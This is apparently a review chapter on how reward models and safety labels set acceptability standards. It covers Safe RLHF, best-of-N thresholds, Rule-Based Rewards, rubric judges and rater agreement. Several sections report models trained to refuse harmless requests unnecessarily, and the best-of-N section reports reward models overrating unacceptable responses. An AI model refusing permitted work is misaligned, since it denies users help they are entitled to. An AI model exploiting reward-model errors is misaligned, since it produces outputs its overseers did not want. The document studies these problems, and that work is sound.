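The 1,000-example test still has weaknesses. It treats the dataset's labels as correct, although the crowdworkers who supplied such labels often disagreed. A cost model trained on labels from the same source gets credit for reproducing the crowdworkers' habits, including any mistakes. The researchers were also comparing another group's method with their own, which they had built on a newer language model. A developer who cares most about missed violations might prefer the original model, which missed none, to one that missed eight.

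### What the zero contributes to training

Safe RLHF uses the zero point of its cost scale to decide how much weight to give safety during training. The language model's reward is its helpfulness score minus λ times its cost. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above a set limit and falls while it is below. The limit is meaningful only because the cost scale has a fixed zero.

Dai and colleagues tested the cost model's design by replacing it with an ordinary safety classifier, which learns from safe/unsafe labels but not from comparisons. Training against the classifier's output improved harmlessness much less. They did not test a cost model trained on comparisons without labels. They argued that removing the labels would stop λ from adjusting, which would turn the method into ordinary reward shaping with a fixed weight on cost. They tested reward shaping with seven weights from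 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, acting as an AI rater, still preferred Safe RLHF. This is indirect evidence for the threshold, because it shows the benefit of adjusting the weight during training, which a developer might do using some other signal.

After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 2.5% of the language model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, down from 53.1% for Alpaca-7B. The whole procedure, including the new prompts and labels in each round, produced this drop.

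Pandit and colleagues measured the effect of the cost model separately from that of the training method. With Safe RLHF's adjustable λ, replacing the original cost model with their own raised the share of safe responses from 64.0% to 75.3%. With their own method, which uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit, the same replacement raised it from 70.3% to 93.6%. Human evaluators judged the responses, but the test favours a cost model that shares the team's safety standard. The prompts came from the team's own collection, and the new cost model had learned from examples that the team labelled under its own rule, which treats any content that could assist misuse as unsafe whatever the user's intent.

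### Choosing the best of several bad responses

A threshold should also prevent best-of-N sampling from returning the least bad of several unacceptable responses. Rho and Lee tested this with simulated raters who could choose the outside option, which rejects every response. They fine-tuned a very small language model to write positive film reviews, then had it write two continuations for each of the openings of 12,000 negative reviews. A sentiment classifier estimated the probability p that a continuation was positive. Rho and Lee used 2(p − 0.5), which runs from −1 to 1, as the continuation's true score and counted anything above 0 as acceptable. They simulated a rater's choice by adding random errors to the two scores and to the outside option's score of 0.

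These simulated raters behave exactly as the outside-option formula assumes, which favours the method in that respect. However, they make large errors. A rater shown a single continuation with the maximum true score of 1 accepts it only 73% of the time.

Rho and Lee trained a reward model on 10,000 of these choices and used it for best-of-N sampling on new prompts. They counted a false acceptance when the winning response had an estimated score above 0 but a true score below 0. False acceptances rose from 104 with one response per prompt to 210 with 32, even though the average true score of the winners also rose. Best-of-N sampling picks the response with the highest estimate, which can be an unacceptable response that the reward model has overrated. If every response to a hard prompt is unacceptable and each has an independent 5% chance of an estimated score above 0, a single response produces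 a false acceptance 5% of the time and the best of 32 produces one 81% of the time.

To counter this, Rho and Lee raise the cut-off as N grows. They first find hard prompts, for which the reward model accepts very few of 150 sampled responses, and record the distribution of scores on those prompts. If F(t) is the share of these scores at or below t, the best of N responses scores at or below t with probability F(t)^N. They choose the cut-off τ that solves

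F(τ)^N = F(0)

This gives the best of N responses the same chance of failing the new cut-off as a single response has of failing a cut-off of 0. If 95% of single responses to hard prompts score below 0, the cut-off for 16 responses is the 99.7th percentile of single-response scores. In the experiment, the cut-offs were 0.599 for 16 responses and 0.748 for 32.

Rho and Lee then generated responses in two batches of 16, stopping after the first batch if its best response passed. False acceptances fell from 210 to 63, the reported 70% reduction, while the average true score dropped only from 0.486 to 0.466. With the same two-batch procedure and a cut-off of 0, they got 225 false acceptances, so the reduction came from the higher cut-off.

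The higher cut-off also reduced the share of acceptable winners that passed from 95.4% to 65.7%, and the number rejected rose from 74 to 548. It rejected about three more acceptable winners for every false acceptance it prevented. The counts for each method add up to 2,000, but Rho and Lee describe a test on 1,000 prompts, so the proportions are safer to use than the totals.

Sentiment is a much simpler standard than a safety policy. The classifier scores every text on one scale, and all the simulated raters use the same cut-off for every prompt. Even so, with 32 responses and a cut-off of 0, the reward model accepted 54% of the unacceptable winners. Rho and Lee did not compare their reward model with one trained on preference pairs and then given a cut-off from a small set of acceptability labels, so the experiment does not show how much the outside option itself contributes.

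### Comparing scores across prompts

Most reward model benchmarks measure within-prompt accuracy, which is how often a model gives the better of two responses to the same prompt the higher score. The prompt offset cancels in every such comparison. The measure also leaves out prompts on which all the responses are equally good or equally bad, where a threshold matters most. These prompts can be common. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) generated six responses to each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. All six responses passed the strict check on 218 prompts and all six failed on 54, so on about half the prompts no pair contains one response that passes and one that fails. A reward model could have perfect within-prompt accuracy and still score every response to the 54 failed prompts above every response to the 218 passed ones.

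Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measure something closer to a standard. They pool the responses to all prompts, keep the 30% with the highest scores, and calculate the average human rating of those responses. This average depends on the prompt offsets as well as the ranking within each prompt.

Their main experiment tests whether training on ratings can improve the offsets. For the n responses to one prompt, let rⱼ be the scores, hⱼ the human ratings and eⱼ = rⱼ − hⱼ the errors, and let a bar denote an average. The usual squared-error loss splits into two parts:

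(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

The first part is zero when the gaps between scores match the gaps between ratings. The second is zero when the prompt's average score equals its average rating, so it determines the prompt offset. The researchers trained three versions of the same reward model. One used both parts, another used both but matched each prompt with a different prompt's average rating, and the third used only the first part.

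A small example shows what the second part does. Suppose raters gave two responses to one prompt 4 and 3, and two responses to another prompt 1 and 0. A reward model that learned only the gap within each pair might score both pairs 0.5 and −0.5. It would rank each pair correctly, but the two highest-scoring of the four responses would be those rated 4 and 1, which average 2.5. If the model also learned each pair's average rating, the top two would be those rated 4 and 3, which average 3.5.

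The researchers fine-tuned two small language models, each with five random seeds, using 5,239 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which one annotator rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. They tested the models on 1,123 new prompts. For the larger model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, the selected set was rated 0.118 points higher with correct averages than with no averages (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160), and 0.111 points higher than with mismatched averages. The smaller model gave similar gains, and the differences were positive for every seed.

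At the larger size, within-prompt accuracy was 0.753 with correct averages and 0.761 without them, so a developer who chose by this usual benchmark would have picked the model that selected worse responses. The gain in the rating of selected responses was 0.118 on a five-point scale. For comparison, existing reward models in a separate HelpSteer test selected sets rated 0.37 to 0.50 points higher than random selection.

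The design holds the base model, data, number of training steps and seeds constant, so it is good evidence that learning the averages caused the gain. It is less certain what the averages mean, because a prompt's average rating reflects the quality of its responses and perhaps also how severe its raters were, and the reward model learns to match the combination.

HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) compared training on ratings with Bradley–Terry training on the same data, and also discussed filtering by absolute score. Nvidia combined the two losses in a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski later made a similar comparison with HelpSteer2's preference pairs and the ratings of the responses in them. At the larger model size, the version that used the correct averages selected a set rated 0.180 points higher than the Bradley–Terry version's and 0.060 points higher than that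 of the version without averages. Its within-prompt accuracy was also higher than that of the version without averages (0.681 against 0.650), so better ranking may explain part of the 0.060-point gain.

Preference pairs don't determine the prompt offset, but a trained network's offsets still contain useful information. To measure this information, the researchers took six existing reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of them trained only on preference pairs. They had two small language models write twelve extra responses to each of 378 HelpSteer prompts. For each prompt, they then subtracted the average score of the extra responses from the scores of the four rated responses. This removes much of the offset without changing how responses to the same prompt rank.

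Centring lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. With the original scores, that average was between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by the ratings themselves. Centring replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses, mostly by selecting fewer from prompts with good responses and more from prompts with poor ones. The two models with the largest drops were trained only on preference pairs. Their offsets were presumably useful because one network scores every prompt, so a flaw it learned to penalise in one prompt's pairs also lowers the scores of responses to other prompts with the same flaw.

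The pattern held on IFEval, where centring lowered the share of selected responses that passed the strict check by 6 to 11 percentage points. Centring also lowered the ratings that two AI raters, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave the selected sets, by 0.10 and 0.22 points respectively. On a set of news summaries, however, one of the six reward models showed no loss.

These offsets are still a poor substitute for a standard. On HelpSteer, differences between prompts account for 45% to 65% of the variation in scores from the 18 reward models and AI raters tested, but only 26% of the variation in human ratings. On HelpSteer2, they account for about none of the variation in human ratings, but 34% to 64% of the variation in scores from the six main reward models. Much of the variation in the HelpSteer2 offsets must therefore come from something other than rated helpfulness.

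Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated that giving each prompt the best possible number of places, without changing the reward model's ranking within each prompt, would improve the selection by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would add only 0.035 to 0.055 points. Some of the calculated improvement is due to luck, because the calculation uses the ratings in hindsight and one person rated each response, but the first gain is still much larger than the second.

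It is unclear whether better selection produces a better language model. The researchers trained one language model on preference data filtered by the original scores and another on data filtered by the centred scores, and AI raters found no difference between the two. Each won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model it started from, so this test would probably have missed a modest benefit.

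Reward models can also learn comparable scores from the reactions of people using a chatbot. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and language models. An AI rater used each user's next message to grade their reaction to the previous response, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers discarded the ambiguous reactions and trained a reward model on about 186,000 responses in four grades. The model, trained with an ordinal regression loss, gives every response an expected grade between 1 and 4, on one scale for all prompts.

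Peng and colleagues report that their reward model is better than conventional reward models at predicting whether a new user reacted well or badly. That test uses the same kind of label as the training data. On HelpSteer's ratings, the 8-billion-parameter version selected a set that averaged 3.24, within the range of the six conventional reward models, and it lost 0.165 points under centring. Training for comparable scores gave it no visible advantage on those ratings. But user satisfaction and annotators' helpfulness ratings are different standards, and a reward model could apply one consistently without matching the other.

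### How easily the boundary moves

User reactions are a risky source of safety labels, because people often complain when a model rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues had an AI rater check the negative reactions for such complaints, and it corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the final dataset. They trained the 4-billion-parameter version with and without this correction and tested both on pairs of responses from RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark. Some prompts were sensitive requests where the preferred response was a refusal, and others were ordinary requests where it was a helpful answer.

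With the correction, the reward model preferred the refusal on 90.4% of the sensitive requests, compared with 28.5% without it. On the ordinary requests, it preferred the helpful answer 72.0% of the time with the correction and 97.0% without it. The correction made the reward model much better at rewarding justified refusals, but also noticeably more likely to reward unnecessary ones. These results show that a tiny share of the labels can determine when the reward model favours refusing. They do not locate a cut-off on the score scale, because both tests compare responses to the same prompt.

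A cut-off can also mean something different when a developer applies it to new data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took their six main reward models and found, for each, the score that kept the top 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts. In five of the six, the same score kept 26% to 35% of the responses on the other half and 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. The larger share on HelpSteer2 need not be an error, since those responses may be better. The two datasets also used different raters and rating procedures, and the researchers could not separate these causes. They had more success with a cut-off fitted to limit the share of selected responses rated below 2. For four of the six reward models, that share stayed within five percentage points of its original value when they applied the cut-off to other data.

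## Experiments that replace overall judgements with written rules

Even when safe/unsafe labels supply a threshold, each rater applies the whole standard in one judgement, and the label does not show how they applied it. Some researchers instead split the written policy into narrow questions, such as whether a response contains an apology, and combine the answers with rules they write in advance, so the same rules apply to every response. A judge, usually a language model, still has to answer each question, and people still have to choose the questions.

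### How Rule-Based Rewards work

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes an early version of this method, which starts from two policies. The content policy sorts users' requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. For example, a request for malware falls into a different category from a request to summarise a news story about a crime. The behaviour policy assigns each category one of three response types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A soft refusal, for users who talk about harming themselves, acknowledges their feelings but declines to provide methods. For all other requests, including harmless ones on sensitive subjects, the model should comply.

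The researchers turned these policies into 21 propositions, or true/false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "provides a complete and accurate response to the request". Rules then sort each response into one of five classes according to which propositions are true. An ideal hard refusal apologises, states that the model cannot help and adds nothing else. A judgmental refusal is unacceptable, and any response with disallowed content goes into the lowest class. The same proposition can count for or against a response depending on the request. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is a flaw in a hard refusal but required in a soft one.

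A language model, the grader, reads the prompt and the response and answers yes or no to each proposition. The method uses the probability of "yes", a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions gives a probability for each class. These numbers, called features and written φᵢ, are added to the score of a reward model that learned only from comparisons of helpfulness:

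R_total(x, y) = r_help(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i. To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four responses to each of several thousand prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the disallowed content. The rules determine the order of the four, so nobody has to rank them. The weights are then adjusted to reduce this loss:

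loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse response) − R_total(better response))

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 point higher. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for the ideal class to −1 for disallowed content. Suppose the helpfulness-only model gives 3 to a recipe for poisonous gas and 0.5 to a flat refusal. With the hand-set weights, the recipe would still lead, 2 to 1.5, and the loss would be 1.5. Weights ten times as large would bring the recipe to −7 and the refusal to 10.5. The right size depends on the scale of the helpfulness score, so a developer who replaces the helpfulness-only model should fit the weights again. In the experiments, the tenfold weights made the language model about as safe as one trained on human safety labels, but it refused more harmless requests than a model trained with fitted weights.

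The total reward has no threshold for acceptability. The fitting procedure compares responses to the same prompt, and the helpfulness score includes an offset that varies by prompt. When Mu and colleagues plotted the rewards, they first subtracted the ideal response's score for each prompt because the base scores differed between prompts. The response classes come closer to a fixed standard, because "ideal" has the same definition for every prompt with the same response type.

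### Rules against human labels

For comparison, the researchers trained another model on human safety labels. The annotators knew both policies and had labelled similar prompts for several months. Following detailed guidelines, they rated four responses to each prompt on a scale of 1 to 7. Members of the research team then judged the final models' responses to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

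| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness data and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness data and Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which penalises a model for doing badly on either. It counts an unnecessary refusal as heavily as disallowed content, which is why a model with no safety training scores higher than the one trained on human labels. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a hard refusal, so the models also had few chances to fail on safety.

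On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, three automated classifiers found disallowed content in 4.0% to 4.8% of the rule-trained model's responses, compared with 0.2% to 1.2% for the model trained on human labels. The results therefore show only that the rules put the boundary between refusing and answering closer to where the researchers wanted it, not that rules make a model safer than human labels do. The evaluators had worked closely with the policies, which qualified them to judge whether a model followed the policies but not whether the policies were right.

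The first model trained on the human labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The instructions had asked for a varied set of responses to each prompt, but had not said how often a harmless prompt should come with a refusal as a bad example. Only a third of the harmless prompts had one, so refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. This imbalance had little to do with the annotators' judgement of individual responses. It was enough to cause the refusals even though safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. Mu and colleagues repaired the dataset by replacing a response to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, and used the repaired version for the comparison in the table.

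Other errors came from gaps in the instructions. When ranking responses about self-harm, some annotators preferred those with a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. A reward model trained on outdated labels produced a language model that refused too often. Adding the rule-based reward made the language model safer and cut unnecessary refusals by about 10 percentage points. With rules, a developer can change the question that the grader answers and apply it to all responses at once, whereas human labels may have to be collected again. This advantage is well supported because the researchers added the rules to the faulty reward models themselves.

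How accurately the rules are applied depends heavily on the grader. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and rewrote the grader's instructions until its answers matched theirs. The largest grader was right on 93.6% of propositions on average, and the three smaller ones on 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8%. The largest was right 99.2% of the time on whether a response contained insults, but only 82.9% on whether it fully complied. A request's category is also a judgement, and a request put in the wrong category is graded by the wrong rules. Human labellers agreed with an automatic classifier on 85% of the prompts it marked as harmless.

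### Labels with a recorded derivation

Rule-Based Rewards mixes the grader's probabilities through fitted weights, so it is hard to trace a reward back to a particular decision. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built preference pairs whose labels anyone can recompute. A language model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, first records ten attributes. Six describe the prompt:

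- its topic, from ten categories such as "benign", "chemistry and biology" and "self-harm"
- whether it has an explicit framing as study, as history or as fiction (three attributes)
- whether it asks for a specific method
- whether it asks for step-by-step instructions

The other four describe the response: whether it mainly refuses, gives substantive information, includes caveats or points to sources of help. The model assigns the prompt attributes once, without seeing any response, so they are the same for both responses in a pair.

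Eight written rules then turn the attributes into a verdict with a rank from 0 to 4, and the response with the higher rank wins. The rules treat a request as operational if it asks for a method or for steps. Most of them fit in a table:

| Prompt | Response refuses | Response gives substantive information |
|---|---|---|
| Benign topic | Unjustified refusal (1) | Helpful compliance (4) |
| Sensitive topic, framed as study, history or fiction, not operational | Unjustified refusal (1) | Helpful compliance (4) |
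| Sensitive topic, operational | Justified refusal (3) | Harmful compliance (0) |
| Sensitive topic, no framing, not operational | No verdict | No verdict |
| Outside the listed topics | No verdict | No verdict |

A response that neither refuses nor gives substantive information is partial compliance (2) on any topic. There is also an exception for self-harm, where a refusal that offers crisis resources counts as justified unless the prompt falls in the second row.

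Lyu and Rahmani checked the rules with a solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all be true at once, and found that no combination of attributes satisfies two rules with different verdicts. They also listed all 5,120 combinations and found 476 that no rule covers. Most of these involve topics outside the categories, but the gap in the fourth row of the table is more worrying. A user who asks whether it is dangerous to mix bleach and ammonia has raised a sensitive topic without a framing or a request for a method, so the rules give no verdict on either a good answer or a refusal.

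Such questions may be common, even though they occupy few of the 5,120 combinations. The experiment can't show how common they are, because it used only pairs that the rules had already labelled using an earlier reading of the prompts. Of the 481 pairs, 465 kept a label, 11 ended in a tie and 5 included a response that no rule covered.

### One pair from attributes to label

In the training data's first pair, the user asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers, based on a passage they supplied. Response A discusses the contrast, and response B declines to analyse advertising for legal services.

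The language model recorded the topic as benign and the framing as historical. It found no study or fictional framing and no request for a method or steps. It recorded A as a substantive response that does not refuse, and B as a refusal with caveats and no substantive information. Because the topic is benign, the first row of the table applies, and the historical framing and the caveats make no difference. A is helpful compliance, with rank 4, so it beats B, which is an unjustified refusal with rank 1.

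The record lets an auditor work out how the label would have changed if the language model had classified the prompt differently. If the model had recorded the topic as deception, the pair would move to the second row because of the historical framing, and A would still win. If it had also recorded a request for a method, the pair would move to the third row. A would then be harmful compliance, with rank 0, and B a justified refusal, with rank 3, so the label would reverse. If it had recorded a sensitive topic but no framing or method, the pair would have no label. The auditor can therefore see which decision the label depends on, but cannot use the rules to check whether that decision was correct.

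### How reliable the individual answers are

Lyu and Rahmani tested the prompt attributes on 200 prompts, each labelled by six people. The reference answer was the raters' most common choice, and tied prompts were left out. The language model's agreement with the reference was 93.7% for requests for a method, 78.6% for topic, 78.5% for study framing and 76.4% for step-by-step instructions. The topic figure is partly an artefact, since 30 of the 40 mismatches involved categories that the raters did not have. The other two low figures reflect a consistent bias towards detecting these attributes. The model wrongly detected a study framing 36 times and missed one once, and it wrongly detected a request for steps 43 times and never missed one.

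On a sensitive topic, wrongly marking a prompt as being for study can give a label to a pair that no rule should cover. Unless the prompt already asked for a method, wrongly marking it as a request for steps makes it operational, so refusal becomes the better response. Lyu and Rahmani did not measure how often these errors changed a label, or check the four response attributes against human judgement.

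For eight prompts, the language model also returned a refusal or a message of support instead of usable attributes. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, where a safety standard is especially important.

Written rubrics still leave room for disagreement. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a dataset in which each rubric has two hard criteria, for requirements the response must meet, and four soft ones, for qualities such as clarity and completeness. Each hard criterion has a weight of 3 and each soft one a weight of 1. GPT-4o marked every criterion as met or unmet. A human annotator then marked 600 of the same criteria without seeing GPT-4o's answers, and their weighted agreement was 90.9%. Most of the disagreement was on the soft criteria.

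The weighting makes agreement look higher than it was, because hard criteria account for a third of the decisions but 60% of the weight. If the annotator and GPT-4o had agreed on every hard criterion, they would have agreed on only about 77% of the soft ones and 85% of all decisions. The true figure for soft criteria must be between 77% and 91%. Total scores were more stable, with the annotator's marks and GPT-4o's putting the same response first in 96% of 50 pairs. However, the researchers had picked pairs to which GPT-4o gave different scores, which excludes the closest cases. The audit also used only one annotator, so it did not measure how often two people would agree on the soft criteria.

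The same rubric can give very different results with different judges. Xie and colleagues used a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to judge criteria for science questions and compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's. The model's written verdicts scored 0.443 on macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and weights met and unmet criteria equally. A small classifier that read the model's internal state scored 0.835, but it had been trained on GPT-4o's verdicts and so had learned GPT-4o's reading of the criteria. When the researchers added responses from two other language models, which were unfamiliar to the classifier, its score fell to 0.741 even though the rubrics had not changed. Training a language model against such a judge can make a rubric even less reliable.

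### Classifiers that read the policy

A developer can also skip the rules and give the policy to a classifier as text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models released in October 2025, takes a written policy and the content to check, then reasons about whether the content violates the policy. The developer can change the standard by changing the text, whereas an ordinary classifier learns its standard from labelled examples and has to be retrained on new ones.

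A classifier that reads the written policy directly removes the delay between a change of policy and a change of labels, but it has to interpret the entire policy each time. Mu and colleagues split their policy into propositions because they had observed that language models judge individual features, such as whether a text contains an apology, more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy.

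Lyu and Rahmani tested this more directly, although with a general-purpose model instead of a dedicated classifier. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, which had also assigned the attributes, a plain-language version of the eight rules and asked for a verdict on each response. On 443 pairs where the verdicts differed in rank, the resulting preference matched the label from the recorded rules on 350 and reversed it on 93.

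The verdicts were further apart than the preferences. In 295 of the 443 pairs, the judge called one response helpful compliance and the other a justified refusal. The rules do not allow both verdicts for the same prompt, because helpful compliance requires a benign topic or a framed request that is not operational, and refusing either is unjustified. The judge saw each response in a separate call, so the response may have affected how the judge read the prompt. For example, a refusal that describes a request as sensitive could make the request look sensitive.

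This inconsistency does not show up in a preference pair, because helpful compliance outranks both kinds of refusal. But a developer who used the verdicts as labels on single responses would teach the reward model that many refusals of harmless requests are acceptable. Assigning the prompt attributes once prevents this kind of inconsistency, even when the shared reading of the prompt is wrong.

Lyu and Rahmani then trained the same language model on each set of labels, using five random seeds per set. They tested it on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and on 655 toxic prompts. The model trained on the recorded rules refused 40.5% of the harmless prompts, and the model trained on the judge's labels refused 45.6%. The gap was similar for every seed. The two models refused about the same share of the toxic prompts, 85.0% and 84.8% respectively.

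The result favours the recorded rules, but the evidence is limited. The rule method selected the pairs, and the researchers designed the comparison after seeing their main results. A program identified refusals from patterns in the first 400 characters of each response, so a response that avoided those patterns could still be unhelpful. Without a figure for the model before training, the test cannot show whether either set of labels improved it.

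### Quality that the rules miss

Written rules suit refusals because refusals have recognisable parts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, studied a harder case, the quality of legal work. They asked a language model to do 30 tasks, such as drafting arguments against a court filing, at three levels of quality. Fifty-one practising lawyers evaluated the results. On some tasks the lawyers scored each response against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task, and on others they chose the better of two responses.

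The lawyers chose the higher-quality response in 66.9% of direct comparisons. Rubric scores put it ahead in 54.2%, counting a tie as half. Comparisons were also quicker, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for a rubric. When the researchers combined all the judgements on each task, the order from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for rubrics. This gap looks much larger than the gap in win rates because each pair of quality levels had about 17 comparisons per task, and if each lawyer is right two-thirds of the time, the majority of 17 is right more than nine times in ten.

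One reason is that, in about three-quarters of cases, responses at different quality levels received the same score on a criterion. The experts' rubrics may have checked for the right legal points, while the responses differed in depth and nuance, which are harder to write into a rubric.

But the comparisons had their own flaw, because the higher-quality response was longer in 99.3% of pairs. To test whether length mattered, Yang and colleagues regenerated the lower-quality response in 300 pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, then asked some of the lawyers to judge those pairs again. The share of choices for the excellent response fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the excellent response gained as much from being longer as it lost from being shorter, the lawyers would choose it about 57.0% of the time at equal length.

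That is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, but the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Longer legal work may really be better, so some of the drop may not be bias. The experiment is good evidence that these rubrics missed differences the researchers had built into the responses, but weaker evidence that lawyers' overall preferences captured legal quality. It also tested only ranking. A law firm could use a rubric with a required score to decide whether a draft is good enough to send to a client, if the rubric's criteria were the right ones.

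### Choosing the rules

Rules make the choice of standard explicit, but two reasonable sets of rules can disagree. In the earlier example, all the raters preferred the response that refused to give a poisonous gas recipe but added safety advice. Under Mu and colleagues' rules, this request calls for a hard refusal, which ideally contains no additional content, so a flat refusal would rank higher.

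Lyu and Rahmani's rules classify both responses as justified refusals and give no label. If the language model decides that the advice on airing the room dominates the response, the rules classify that response as harmful compliance, like the recipe. Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge that their rules do not test whether substantive information is harmful or a safe alternative. No solver can find this problem, because the rules are consistent and only lack the attribute that would distinguish the two responses.

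Written rules can also leave out part of the standard. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o condense longer rubrics to six criteria per prompt, then checked 50 of the results by hand. Three had lost a core requirement. One, for a browser game based on Rocket League, left out the game's main mechanics. A judge could apply that rubric perfectly and still reward a game that did not work as the user wanted.

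Some methods give up a fixed combination of rules to cover more situations. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) generated a pool of 100 safety rules with GPT-4 and trained a model to choose five of them for each pair of responses. The model favours rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the two responses differ most, because Li and colleagues argue that the rules with the largest differences are the most informative about which response is better. An AI rater scores both responses on the five rules, and the response with the higher average is treated as the better one. In January 2025 their reward model had the highest safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses.

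The method applies a different standard to a response depending on what it is compared with. Suppose, for simplicity, that it chooses one rule per pair and that all the rules are equally relevant:

| Response | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

Suppose an AI rater scores responses A, B and C on three rules, and the label for each pair depends only on the rule where the two responses differ most. A beats B on rule 1, B beats C on rule 2, and C beats A on rule 3. Averaging the three rules would give every response a score of 0.3. A reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot reproduce all three labels, even if the AI rater applied every rule accurately.

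## Audits of how consistently raters apply a standard

Written rules define what raters must judge, but the labels still depend on how consistently raters judge it. Researchers measure this consistency by comparing different raters' judgements of the same content, or one rater's judgements of the same or similar content at different times.

### Agreement between raters

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to continue book excerpts cheerfully and to summarise texts. Hired raters saw four outputs for each input and picked the best. When the researchers made the same kind of choice, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired raters 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on cheerful continuations.

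The four outputs were often similar, so people who understood the task the same way could easily pick different ones. This made quality control difficult, because a rater who disagreed with the researchers had not necessarily been careless.

Raw percentages are also hard to compare, because guessing succeeds more often on some tasks than on others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

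Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater used each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose two raters each label the same 100 responses:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 75 | 10 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 10 | 5 |

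Suppose two raters label the same 100 responses as safe or unsafe and agree on 80 of them. If each rater calls 85 responses safe, their expected chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then only 0.055/0.255, or 0.22. Of the 25 responses that at least one rater calls unsafe, both call only five unsafe. If each rater had called half the responses unsafe, 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

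Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed on safety 66.5% of the time. If different workers called the same share of responses unsafe, this corresponds to a kappa of at most 0.33, where kappa is agreement corrected for chance. Assuming 25% agreement by chance, the 2019 agreement rates correspond to kappas of 0.47 among the researchers, and 0.28 and 0.17 between the researchers and the hired raters.

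### Agreement of raters with themselves

Two raters may disagree because they hold different standards, but that cannot explain why one person gives the same content different scores. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers were only weakly related. Many apparently had no settled opinion and answered anyway.

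Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same pattern in two public datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a small language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted the scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of these pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%.

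Much of the apparent inconsistency could reflect real differences within the "similar" pairs. In PRISM, the researchers matched the prompts but not the replies, and raters are supposed to score different replies differently. Of the 136 conflicts that Ghafouri and colleagues examined more closely, only 65 involved identical replies, and in 44 of those both replies came from the same model.

The conflict rate also hardly depended on how similar the prompts were. In a large pool of PRISM pairs, it was 54.0% at the loosest similarity threshold and 54.8% at the strictest. Ghafouri and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but if raters were reacting inconsistently to similar content, conflicts should become rarer as the content becomes more alike. We would expect a flat rate if the scores depended mostly on the replies.

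The conflict rate in PRISM also depends on which pairs are included. The 136 conflicts came from 683 pairs, a rate of 19.9%. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold used 43,933 pairs and found a rate of 54.9%. The median of 56.4% is much closer to the second figure, and the paper does not explain how the two sets of pairs differ.

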